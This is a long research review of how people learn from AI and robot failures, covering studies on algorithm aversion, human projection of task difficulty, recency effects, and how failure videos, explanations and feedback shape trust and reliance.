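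Newer models may also have fewer error patterns to teach. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school maths problems by the skill they required, then looked for skills on which a model got at least a third of the problems wrong, leaving out one skill that would have skewed the results. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%, so someone who learned that weakness perfectly would still have no warning of the other 89%. Both models are now old, and if this trend has continued, the errors of current models may be even harder to sum up in a few lessons.

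People still need feedback to notice when a newer model is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed questions with language models that kept giving them bad advice. Without feedback, people who were unsure of their own answer ended up agreeing with the model 89% of the time, compared with 44% for people who began confident. With feedback, reliance fell, and confident people followed the model only 21% of the time. Because the advice was consistently bad, the experiment doesn't show whether feedback helps people tell a model's good advice from its bad advice.

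### Failures with a hidden condition

Experience may not be enough when a failure depends on something people wouldn't think to check. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, for example, describes a game study in which the researchers planted the AI's failures. Players defended a base in StarCraft II with two groups of five marines and could hand one group to an AI. The AI failed in about a third of the rounds, and one of the planted conditions for failure required the player to have an odd number of marines.

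The players had 50 to 100 hours' experience of the game. The researchers found no evidence that they got significantly better at understanding or using the AI until they had seen explanations of its behaviour. The explanations let players replay a round, select one of the AI's actions and see which features of the situation had led to it. Afterwards, many players worked around the failures.

Before that, players had formed their own theories. Some decided after a few failures that the AI was terrible and didn't want to use it. Others thought of it as a person, and one said it was "scared of the big enemies". Some understood the correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. The researchers report that players benefited from seeing clear contrasts between good and bad behaviour, along with a consistent explanation in the language of the game, though they didn't test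 this separately.

This differs from the experiments with pictures, in which feedback helped and explanations didn't. One possible reason is that the game's explanations named the features that mattered, while a heat map leaves people to work out the rule for themselves. The game's conditions were also harder to discover, because people naturally look at the layout of a picture, but few players would think to check whether they had an odd number of marines.

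### Robots that act out what they cannot do

Some robot failures are poor examples because an onlooker can't tell what went wrong. If a robot takes hold of a heavy cup and stops, it might have run out of power, crashed or stopped to wait for permission. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed movements that make the reason clearer. The robot keeps its hand on the cup and raises its elbow three times, as if straining to lift the cup, lowering the elbow after each attempt.

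For each task, software keeps the hand where the robot got stuck and finds a smooth motion in which the elbow, shoulder and base move in the direction the hand should have gone. When a shelf won't move, for example, the whole robot leans towards it.

The researchers showed 120 people videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new movements, and the other half saw the robot repeatedly approach the object and back away. Of those who saw the new movements, 95% identified what the robot was trying to do, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated approach. People also ranked possible causes of the failure. On average, the true cause ranked second with the new movements and third with the repeated approach, which is no better than chance.

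An owner who understands that the cup was too heavy can expect trouble with a full kettle, while one who suspects a flat battery might charge the robot and try again. This benefit is plausible, but Kwon and colleagues didn't ask people to predict other failures. People also rated the robot with the new movements as more trustworthy, even though it failed just as often. The method is limited to tasks in which the robot can't move its hand or an object where it needs to go, so it couldn't show an owner that the robot had failed to see a glass.

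### When an example beats a sentence

None of these experiments compared describing a failure in a sentence with showing an example of it, so the best guide is what made each kind of training succeed or fail. Examples seem most useful when people can recognise a pattern more easily than a developer can describe it. Participants learned to predict an AI's answers from the look of a scene, which would be hard to put into a short rule. Similarly, a warning that a robot drops things "near the limit of its reach" doesn't specify how near, but a video would show the owner.

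A sentence is better than examples when a failure has many possible explanations. Suppose a robot drops a tall, wet, heavy glass vase on a high shelf. The failure might depend on any combination of those five features, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible rules, including the rule that the robot drops everything. Each further example can rule out at best half of the remaining rules, so even if the robot behaves consistently, an owner would need at least five more well-chosen examples to find the right one. The sentence "It drops wet objects" gives the owner the right rule immediately, provided it is true and the owner believes it.

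A developer can also combine the two, using the sentence to name the feature that matters and a pair of examples to show its effect. For the vase, the developer could add one video of the robot dropping a wet mug and another of it safely carrying the same mug when dry.

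## How people generalise from one success or failure to other tasks

People revise their expectations of how an AI will do on other tasks more readily after seeing it fail than after seeing it succeed, but a bigger revision doesn't necessarily help them predict where it will fail next. They partly judge what is hard for an AI by what is hard for humans, and they expect an AI that is bad at one thing to be bad at others too.

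### When one answer changes expectations about another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people generalise from one task to another the human generalisation function. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), the chance a person gives model *f* of answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to question *x*′. Subtracting the person's earlier estimate, *b*(*x* | *f*), gives the change in their estimate after seeing that answer.

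An online survey measured how seeing a language model's answer to one question changed people's predictions about another. People rated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, then rated its chance on the first question again. The questions came from 79 tasks, including school chemistry, law and logic puzzles.

In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, seeing the answer to one question usually did not change people's expectations about the other. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change expectations, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. The final 18,972 examples include far more changes than random pairs would have produced.

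People's reactions were fairly predictable. BERT predicted whether most people would change their rating on 492 new pairs of questions, with an AUC of 0.81. A simple rule that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. So people generalised partly within the same task, but the wording of the questions also mattered.

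Vafa and colleagues then applied BERT to 10,000 random pairs. On average, BERT predicted a 0.46 probability that a person would revise their expectation after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. These figures don't show how much expectations changed or whether they became more accurate. The difference isn't necessarily a bias, because a failure is more informative to someone who expects success.

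The relative difficulty of the questions may explain part of the difference. BERT predicts that a right answer to a basic colour question would probably not change what people expect on a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to. This is reasonable if an LLM that fails easy questions usually fails hard ones. One participant explained a rating by saying, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

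A model can also get one question right and another wrong when the two look almost identical to a person. Llama-2, one of the language models the researchers tested, correctly worked out one player's position after a series of swaps in a football team. People who saw a right answer to this question became more confident of a right answer to a nearly identical one, which Llama-2 got wrong.

### How a better model can do worse in use

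Mistaken expectations can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of model *f*'s use that people devote to question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An ordinary benchmark uses the same questions for every model, so a model that correctly answers every question another model does, and more, can't score lower. But when people choose the questions, *h* depends on what they believe about each model, and the model that can answer more questions can score lower.

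The researchers give an example with two models. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn before multivariable. A user correctly concludes that A is limited to arithmetic but wrongly concludes that B can do all mathematics. The numbers below assume 100 questions of each kind.

| | Model A | Model B |
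|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Right | Right |
| Single-variable calculus | Wrong | Wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | Wrong | Right |
| What the user gives it | Arithmetic only | All three |
| Right answers in use | 100 of 100 | 200 of 300 |

Model B is at least as good as model A on every question, yet its accuracy in use is 67%, compared with 100% for A. B gives 100 more right answers than A but also 100 wrong ones, so the user is worse off with B only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. If each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong answer cancels out five right ones, A has a net value of 100 and B has a net value of −300.

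Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one does at least as well as the other on every question, provided the better model gets at least one question wrong and the other gets at least one right. Their proof relies on a case where people use the better model only for a question it gets wrong and the other only for a question it gets right, so it doesn't show how often reversals happen.

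To see whether it happened with real models, the researchers compared eight that were available in 2024. They didn't ask people about each one. Instead, they used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing a single answer, then scored those beliefs on 500 random pairs of questions. For each pair, the score was

*y b* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model answered the second question correctly and 0 otherwise, *b* is the estimated belief that it would, and *α* is the extra weight on wrong answers. They divided the total by the highest possible score. A person who weighs mistakes this way should use a model only when its chance of being right is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99.

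At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models (0.569) and the much smaller Alpaca scored lowest (0.466). At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored lower than Alpaca (0.379 versus 0.392). Vafa and colleagues concluded that short interactions with the larger models could give people false confidence.

That gap of 0.013 is small, and it doesn't show that GPT-4 was more dangerous to use. At the 99% threshold, the score mainly measures how much people would doubt a model's ability to answer the questions it gets wrong. Dividing by the highest possible score removes nearly all credit for getting fewer questions wrong. All eight models are long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but the calculus example still applies to any system whose abilities don't follow the order people expect.

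### Judging an AI by what is hard for humans

In the calculus example, the user assumes that anything able to do the harder mathematics can also do the easier kind. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, and represent it with a formula for how difficult a person thinks a task is for an AI:

perceived difficulty = *λ* × difficulty for humans + (1 − *λ*) × difficulty for the AI

A person with a *λ* of 1 judges the AI entirely by human standards, and one with a *λ* of 0 doesn't project human standards onto it at all. In the model, people also assume that the AI has a single level of ability, so they treat failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability and success on a hard one as strong evidence of high ability.

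The researchers tested this with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. An early version of ChatGPT got 82% right, and it failed about a fifth of the problems people found easy and about a fifth of those they found hard.

In the first experiment, 911 people tried to solve ten of these problems and estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving each one. Their average estimate was 80%, very close to its actual success rate. But they gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low. Difficulty was the main clue they used to tell problems apart, but it did not help them predict which ones ChatGPT would solve.

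Participants then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a problem that was hard for humans, saw its result on a different problem, and revised their estimate. The results imply that failing an easy problem lowered estimates by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one, and that solving a hard problem raised them by about 13 points more than solving an easy one. In an interview, Raux described this as overreacting to both successes on hard problems and mistakes on easy ones (Zaino, 2025, *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*).

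How hard a task is for humans affected how people learned from both successes and failures, but it mattered more after successes. Dreyfuss and Raux offer one possible explanation, that people also generalise directly between similar tasks. People were predicting performance on a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem would seem especially relevant and a failure on an easy one less so.

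Neither adjustment was justified for this AI, because human difficulty didn't predict its failures. Both would be sensible for a system that struggles with the same tasks as people. A small test by Vafa and colleagues, limited to chemistry questions and logic puzzles, also suggests that people's assumptions are better suited to predicting other humans than language models. People who saw one answer from a human could judge fairly well whether that person would get another question right. When the answer came from a language model, their confidence was less clearly related to its success.

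### Learning to divide work between people and an AI

People might stop judging how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it is for humans once they have seen enough results. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by asking people to assign 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either an AI or a randomly chosen human. After each choice, participants saw whether the one they chose had succeeded. Half the problems were easy for humans and half were hard.

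| | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy problems | 78% | 66% |
| Success on hard problems | 23% | 66% |

At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI. The researchers' model predicts that anyone who projects fully will never settle on this division, and will instead conclude that the AI is either better than humans at everything or worse at everything.

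Some participants worked with an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. Others worked with an AI that the researchers described as a "black box", without any human references. Of the people who worked with Morgan, 34% gave it everything and 55% made the best choice. Of those who worked with the black box, 15% gave it everything and 73% made the best choice.

Most people learned to divide the work even when the AI seemed human, so full projection doesn't describe their behaviour. Giving every problem to the AI was a fairly small mistake. This would be expected to solve 13.2 of the last 20 problems, compared with 14.4 for the best division of work and 10.1 for humans alone.

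These results come from 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black box also reduced the share who gave everything to the AI, but it didn't lead more people to the best choice. Many participants seem not to have realised which problems were harder for humans, so the researchers labelled the two groups of problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. Describing an AI in less human terms may help, but the evidence that it improves people's choices is limited.

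### Errors that no human would make

People also judge an AI by how strange its mistakes seem. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a parenting website's chatbot, which matches each question to an answer written in advance. When Dewey matches a question wrongly, it gives a good answer to a different question. In one example, someone asks which brand of car seat to buy. Answers about where to install the seat and about brands of baby food are both useless, but the first is an understandable mistake and the second is bizarre.

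The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers from a chatbot called Dewey, followed by two useless ones. One group saw useless answers that were reasonable misunderstandings, and the other saw unreasonable ones, but other parents had rated both sets as equally unhelpful. Participants' estimates of how often Dewey was right fell 80% further after the unreasonable errors. When offered a link to either Dewey or a list of parenting articles, 39% of those who saw unreasonable errors chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Only about 6 people in the unreasonable-error group and 15 in the reasonable-error group used Dewey in the next three weeks.

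Both groups judged the same chatbot, Dewey, so their estimates differed because of which errors they saw. The researchers asked only about Dewey's overall accuracy, so the difference doesn't show that either group could tell which questions it would misunderstand.

Raux suggested to Zaino that developers could give more weight in training to the errors that damage trust most. This would help users anticipate an AI's failures if it then failed mainly on questions that people also find confusing. But if the training only made wrong answers look more reasonable, users would trust the AI more without knowing any better when to doubt it.

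### When easy and hard errors had similar effects

A later experiment found no clear sign that errors on easy tasks put people off more than errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people in the United States evaluated an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They watched it attempt ten diagrams and predicted each result before seeing it. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

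They then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. Each successful diagram earned $0.50. For each diagram, the software drew a random price. If participants had bid at least that much, they paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants did best by bidding exactly what the chance was worth to them. For instance, someone who expects a 60% chance of success and doesn't mind risk should bid $0.30.

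| Errors seen | Average bid | Bid if the observed success rate continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 of 10 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 of 10 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column is calculated for someone indifferent to risk and doesn't appear in the paper. Seeing more errors lowered bids, but only by 6 cents from the first group to the last, while the observed success rates would have justified a drop of 20 cents. Participants had some reason to discount the results they saw, because someone else had written the instructions for those diagrams.

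People who saw errors on simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who saw errors on complex diagrams bid $0.25. The difference was not significant, which surprised Anthis and colleagues, but a modest effect is still possible. The estimated difference was about one cent with a standard error of about one cent, so the true difference could plausibly be three cents, roughly the amount by which two extra errors lowered bids.

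Other results from the same experiment suggest that easy errors did affect some beliefs. Easy errors lowered agreement with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" slightly more than hard errors did. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors also bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. This last result came from exploring the data afterwards, so it needs another test.

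### Unexpected patterns and unclear ones

Anthis and colleagues explain the similar bids by distinguishing alignment from clarity. A failure pattern is aligned if it matches what the user expected beforehand, and clear if the user can tell where the system succeeds and fails. A calculator's abilities are very unlike a person's, since it excels at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. Its failure pattern is still clear, because people know what it can't do.

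Users can learn an unexpected pattern of errors through experience, as players did in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game when they learned rules such as "red and square". They may never learn a pattern that depends on something they can't see, such as the temperature of a robot's motor.

In the diagram experiment, both error patterns were fairly clear. Participants saw the diagrams in rough order of complexity, so the failures were grouped at one end of the sequence, and they then saw a summary. This may be why it mattered little whether the errors matched their expectations. In the maths experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people saw just one result before revising their estimate, so they had to rely on assumptions about difficulty. Clarity could plausibly explain this difference, but neither experiment varied it. Anthis and colleagues propose varying clarity by making errors random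 or tying them to details that users would rarely notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect errors with an unclear pattern to reduce reliance more than unexpected errors do.

Average bids also can't show whether participants learned the pattern. Someone who realises that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, so their average across the eight new diagrams (two simple, two complex and four in between) might not change. Groups could therefore have similar averages whether everyone learned the pattern or nobody did. Comparing each group's bids for simple and complex diagrams would help to settle this.

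### Expecting an AI's abilities to rise and fall together

People can judge an AI's overall ability correctly and still misjudge its strengths and weaknesses. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. Two thirds of them then saw the real scores. The researchers chose AI models that performed about as well as the human partners on each topic.

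Without feedback, people expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3 questions out of 12, but another person to beat them by only 0.8. With feedback, they adjusted their expectations during the first four to six sets and then changed them little. After all 16 sets, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

Kelly and colleagues analysed these estimates with item response theory, which is also used in school testing. It treats a score as depending on the difference between a person's ability and a task's difficulty, *a* − *d*. They compared two versions of the model. In the first, participants credited their partner with one general ability, and in the second, with a separate ability for each topic. The second version predicted participants' estimates better, so people did notice that an AI was better at some topics than others.

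However, they expected the AI's abilities to be much more closely linked than a person's, even after feedback showed otherwise. Those with a less accurate AI at first overestimated it overall, but on average underestimated it on maths and video games. After the first round of results, they lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts. This made their overall estimate more accurate, but their estimates for maths and video games less accurate. In the last round, their estimates still varied less between topics than the AI's actual scores did.

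Projection doesn't fully explain this pattern, because participants treated AI partners differently from human ones. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate of another person's score but barely changed their estimate of the AI's. In the maths experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, how hard a problem was for humans affected people's expectations of ChatGPT about half as strongly as their expectations of other people. People seem to use human difficulty as a rough guide to how an AI will perform, while also assuming that the AI has one general level of competence.

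Participants saw only four sets on each topic, and more experience might have separated the estimates further. The AI models were also early ones, and trivia is an unusual use for them.

### Missing which kind of error is more common

Many users don't notice a pattern in an AI's errors even when nine out of ten are of the same kind. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's researchers. Players watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood in each vessel is flowing or has stalled.

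In the study, a simulated assistant recommended an answer, and every version of it was right 75% of the time. One version missed 9 in 20 stalled vessels but flagged only 1 in 20 flowing ones as stalled. Another had the opposite weakness, and a third made both errors equally often. Players saw the correct answer after each of the first 40 videos with the assistant, then judged 40 more without feedback. Afterwards, Inkpen and colleagues asked them which error the assistant made more often.

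| Assistant's more common error | Answered correctly | Said both were equal | Named the other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing stalled vessels | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Flagging flowing vessels | 5 | 10 | 1 |

Only 9 of these 33 players answered correctly, although the researchers had already asked them the same question after the first 40 videos. The players had other things to attend to besides the assistant's record. The owner of a home robot does too, and may not keep count of its errors either.

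Players could still reject bad advice without knowing the pattern. They rejected about 20% of each assistant's correct recommendations, but about 68% of the wrong ones from the assistant that flagged flowing vessels and 48% from the one that missed stalls. The gap probably arose because players were already better at recognising flowing vessels, so they could see when the first assistant was wrong. Many said they followed the assistant only when they were unsure. This works when people can check each answer, but someone deciding whether to send a robot for a vase has no result to check yet.

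### Why a larger update can leave people no wiser

For anticipating failures, it matters less how far expectations fall than which tasks they fall for. Suppose a robot succeeds at 60% of tasks with glasses and 98% of tasks with towels, and its owner expects 90% for both. After seeing it drop a glass, the owner might react in any of these ways:

| Reaction | Expects with glasses | Expects with towels | Average gap from the true rates | AUC |
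|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 90% | 90% | 19 points | 0.50 |
| Doubts it with glasses | 70% | 90% | 9 points | 0.79 |
| Doubts it with everything | 70% | 70% | 19 points | 0.50 |

The AUC assumes equal numbers of both tasks. The owner who doubts everything changed their expectations the most, but can't tell failures from successes any better than the owner who changed nothing. The doubting owner's estimates are no closer to the true rates either, because the new mistake about towels cancels out the improvement for glasses.

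If the robot had dropped the glass because of a fault that affects all its work, such as a worn gripper, the owner would be right to doubt it on every task. Revising their expectations after a failure therefore helps people only if they know, or can find out, what the failed task has in common with the next one. The owner could learn more by asking the robot to fold a few towels than by thinking about the broken glass.

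## Which observed failures lower expectations, and whether later success restores them

In the main experiment on this question, people who watched a robot fail lost the most confidence in its next attempt at the same task when it had looked clumsy or stuck. Some smooth mistakes hardly lowered their confidence, and one or two successes restored most of what they had lost. Other studies suggest that people also react to how serious and how recent a failure was. Few of these studies checked whether people's expectations became more accurate.

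### Algorithm aversion

The best-known finding about watching a machine err concerns algorithm aversion, the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether seeing an algorithm's errors causes this aversion. In their first study, 361 people predicted how well business students had done, using details from the students' applications. Depending on their group, they first saw the results of 15 predictions by a statistical model, of 15 predictions of their own, of both, or of neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students, with $1 paid for each prediction that was close enough.

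The model outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies, but people who had seen its results were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human. Losing some confidence is reasonable for anyone who had expected a nearly perfect model. Choosing the human is harder to defend, because someone who has seen both records only needs to pick the better one. But people had to choose one forecaster for all ten students, so their choices showed how much they relied on the model overall, not whether they had learned which predictions to doubt.

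Later research suggests that the effect depends on the circumstances. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2021) reported that people lost more trust in robot partners than in human ones after a violation of trust, but only when they could attribute the violation to a specific cause, such as poor ability. By contrast, *Judging Robot Ability* (2024) found that once people had formed a strong first impression of a robot, their stated judgements gave too much weight to signs of competence.

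### Betting on a robot

Violette and colleagues used bets to measure how confidence changes after a failure. They gave 326 people $10 each and asked them to judge a robot arm that had to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each of three videos, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a fair coin toss, and lost the money if the bet failed. They also rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5.

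The first video was one of 11. Five showed a failure, five showed the same failures immediately followed by a success, and one showed only a success. The other two videos always showed successes. After the last video, participants chose between the robot and the coin once more, this time with no money at stake.

The researchers combined each choice and rating into a signed-confidence score:

score = choice × confidence

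Confidence counts as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, so scores run from −5 to +5 and are never zero. Someone who switches from the robot to the coin, with a confidence of 3 both times, drops six points. An average drop of three points could mean that half the group switched like this and the other half didn't change their answers.

A bet on the robot implies that the person thinks it has at least a 50% chance of succeeding. A bet on the coin is harder to interpret, because someone certain that the robot will fail should choose the coin but might still report low confidence in that bet, since the coin loses half the time.

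| What the robot did | Change after the failure alone | Change if it then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse: froze for 15 seconds, then gave up | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| No failure | – | +1.31 |

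Violette and colleagues conclude that mistakes do less damage than slips and lapses. Their test for differences between the five failures gave a *p*-value of 0.034, but this rose to 0.068, above their threshold of 0.05, after correction for the three tests they had planned. That test could also show only whether the five averages differed, not whether mistakes as a group differed from the rest.

A direct comparison, calculated from the paper's averages and standard errors, gives its conclusion more support. Slips and lapses lowered the score by about 2.2 points more than mistakes did, with a standard error of 0.8. Excluding the thermos case, which many people took for a success, the difference is about 1.8 points. But nobody planned this comparison in advance, and each average comes from only about 30 people, so the ranking is plausible but needs another test.

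The researchers suggest people may have given the robot partial credit. With the stapler and the thermos, it showed that it could pick something up and drop it in the trash, but with the marker it got both the object and the destination wrong. One person who saw the stapler video wrote, "I know it is capable but not sure overall." Some people who saw the marker video thought the robot was disobedient rather than incapable.

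### Mistakes that people may not learn from

People may learn little from a smooth mistake even when they notice it. The researchers added the stapler and the marker because the 42% who took the thermos video for a success had no failure to learn from. Nearly everyone who saw the stapler video recognised the failure, but only 3 of 30 gave it as a reason for their next bet, compared with 14 of 30 for the slip and 12 of 28 for the lapse. Anyone who had bet on the robot also learned that they had lost $2.

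A robot that can't tell a bottle from a thermos will probably throw away the thermos again if someone leaves it on the table, while a gripper that stays closed once may open the next time. The failures that affected people's bets least, such as throwing away the thermos, could therefore be the most likely to recur. The experiment can't test this, because a person staged each video by controlling the arm remotely.

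Nobody can say whether the bets were well calibrated, because the robot had no true success rate to compare them with. Participants who ignored the first failure did earn more, because the next two videos always showed successes, but they could not have predicted this from the first video. Betting on the robot both times cost nothing, while each bet on the coin cost an average of $1.

Unnoticed mistakes can also distort what kind of failure an owner expects. Suppose a robot fails at 20 of 100 tasks, 10 of those failures are mistakes, and its owner takes 42% of the mistakes for successes. The owner's count of successes would be only slightly off, at about 84 instead of 80. But mistakes would make up only about 37% of the failures they noticed, instead of 50%, so they might prepare for the wrong kind of failure.

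A written failure case, such as "It sometimes throws away the wrong container", could be especially useful because the owner might otherwise watch the error without recognising it. People might also miss the error in a video of an example failure, unless a caption describes what went wrong.

### What a success restores

When the robot failed and then succeeded in the same video, confidence rose by an average of 1.1 points across the five kinds of failure, compared with 1.3 points when it succeeded without failing first. Violette and colleagues found no significant differences among these six groups. This makes sense, because the bottle ended up in the trash each time and everyone who had bet on the robot kept their money.

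Confidence rose by only 0.23 points after a slip followed by a success, about 1.1 points less than after a success with no slip. The groups were so small that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to three points. The result therefore doesn't show that a quick recovery makes every failure harmless.

Two more successes restored most of the confidence that people had lost. By the end, 95% of participants chose the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Those who had first seen a failure without a recovery averaged 3.88, while everyone else averaged 4.58. Both scores were higher than before the first video.

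That gap doesn't necessarily mean people held the failure against the robot for too long. An ideal reasoner who began with a Beta(1, 1) belief, which treats every success rate as equally likely, would expect a 60% success rate after one failure and two successes, and 80% after three successes. This reasoner would bet on the robot in both cases. The 95% figure therefore shows that nearly everyone thought the robot was more likely to succeed than fail, which is a low standard for a machine that handles someone's belongings.

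Every bet also involved the same bottle and trash can. An owner who regains confidence after two successes with a bottle still has to decide how far those successes apply to other tasks.

### Judging a failure by its consequences

People may react to how dangerous a failure is even when they are supposed to judge only how well the system works. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) ran three experiments with 33 people each. Participants saw 48 sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks. A simulated AI had marked in red the people it detected, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how well it did its job.

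The first experiment varied whether the people the AI missed were easy or hard to see, where they were, and how many images the error affected.

| What the AI did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Found everyone | 95 |
| Missed people who were hard to see | 66 |
| – far from the train and off the track | 82 |
| – close to the train and on the track | 36 |
| Missed people who were easy to see | 54 |

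Participants were somewhat more forgiving when the missed person was hard to see, but the miss still lowered their ratings of the AI by about 30 points. Ratings fell from 69 to 56 when a miss lasted three images instead of two, then stayed at about the same level even if the AI missed the person in all ten.

The missed person's position changed the ratings most, by up to 46 points, even though a video had told participants that the AI's only job was to detect people and that it couldn't judge danger. Position shows how much harm a miss could do, while visibility better predicts whom the AI will miss next. An inspector deciding whether a train is safe needs to know both. But someone who mainly remembers that the AI missed a person on the track might expect it to do worse near tracks, when it actually does worse at detecting people who are partly hidden.

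Müller didn't ask participants to predict the AI's next error, so this confusion is only a possibility. The effect of visibility is also uncertain, because people who were hard to see were often further away. In many of the sequences with hard-to-see people, the AI was only slow to detect someone, whereas in obvious misses it had often lost a person it had already detected.

The ratings also show that an asymmetry between success and failure can come from how people use the scale. Many participants started at full marks and subtracted points for errors, so a failure could lower a rating but an impressive success couldn't raise it. An AI that found every person in a scene was rated about 95 whether there was one person or more than eight, even though the larger group was harder.

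A few errors also affected people's overall judgement more than their ratings of individual images. When the AI missed people who were easy to see, participants rated the ten images 69 on average but the sequence as a whole only 54.

### When the failures come last

Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024), in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, found a similar gap in what people remembered about a robot. They showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a table. It succeeded in two, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. Everyone saw the same videos, but the order varied, with the failures first, in the middle or last. Participants rated the robot's competence from 1 to 7 after each video, then played a short memory game and rated its competence overall.

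| Position of the failures | Average rating after each video | Overall rating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.46 | 3.44 |
| Middle | 3.73 | 3.56 |
| Last | 3.61 | 2.18 |

The ratings after each video did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw the failures last gave the robot a much lower overall rating and trusted it less. This is a recency effect, in which the latest events affect judgments more than earlier ones.

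Giving more weight to recent trials can be sensible. If a robot's gripper is wearing out, its last two attempts predict the next one better than its first two. The overall ratings don't show whether participants reasoned this way or remembered the last trials best. Instead of relying on memory, an owner could record the result of each task and what the robot was handling.

Luebbers and colleagues suggest that robots could use this effect to adjust people's trust, for example by continuing to work after a failure so that the interaction ends well. For people who trust a robot too much, they suggest making its likely failures more prominent. But rearranging the tasks wouldn't tell people which ones the robot is likely to fail, and always finishing with an easy task could hide a serious weakness.

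Two larger experiments found much weaker order effects. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) showed 713 people blurred photos in which an AI had drawn a box where it predicted a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the AI was right for 60% of the 40 photos, but its errors came mostly in the first half for one group, mostly in the second half for another and evenly throughout for a third. Trust ratings were almost identical in the three groups.

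The timing of the AI's errors had a small effect on what people did with difficult photos. When the AI's box was wrong, the boxes participants chose overlapped with it by 19% if most errors had come early and 24% if most had come late. Early errors may have made people slightly more careful when they were unsure.

In the second experiment, the AI was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time in one session. Participants then heard that it had been updated, and the new version was right 60% of the time for everyone. Their experience of the earlier version had no significant effect on how much they agreed with the new one. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations after the update. Resetting would be useful if an update changes a system's weaknesses, but it could lead people to discard a lesson that still applies.

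The two sets of results may differ because the participants who saw the boxes could judge each one themselves and saw a mixture of right and wrong ones to the end. The people who watched the robot arm saw it end with two complete failures, and gave their overall rating from memory.

### Meeting a system's weaknesses first

First impressions can matter more when people choose how closely to check an AI's work. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), 110 students were asked to find out whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students could watch 30 cooking videos and use an AI to search them. Four rules involved things the AI recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. Some students saw the AI's strengths first, while others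 saw its weaknesses first.

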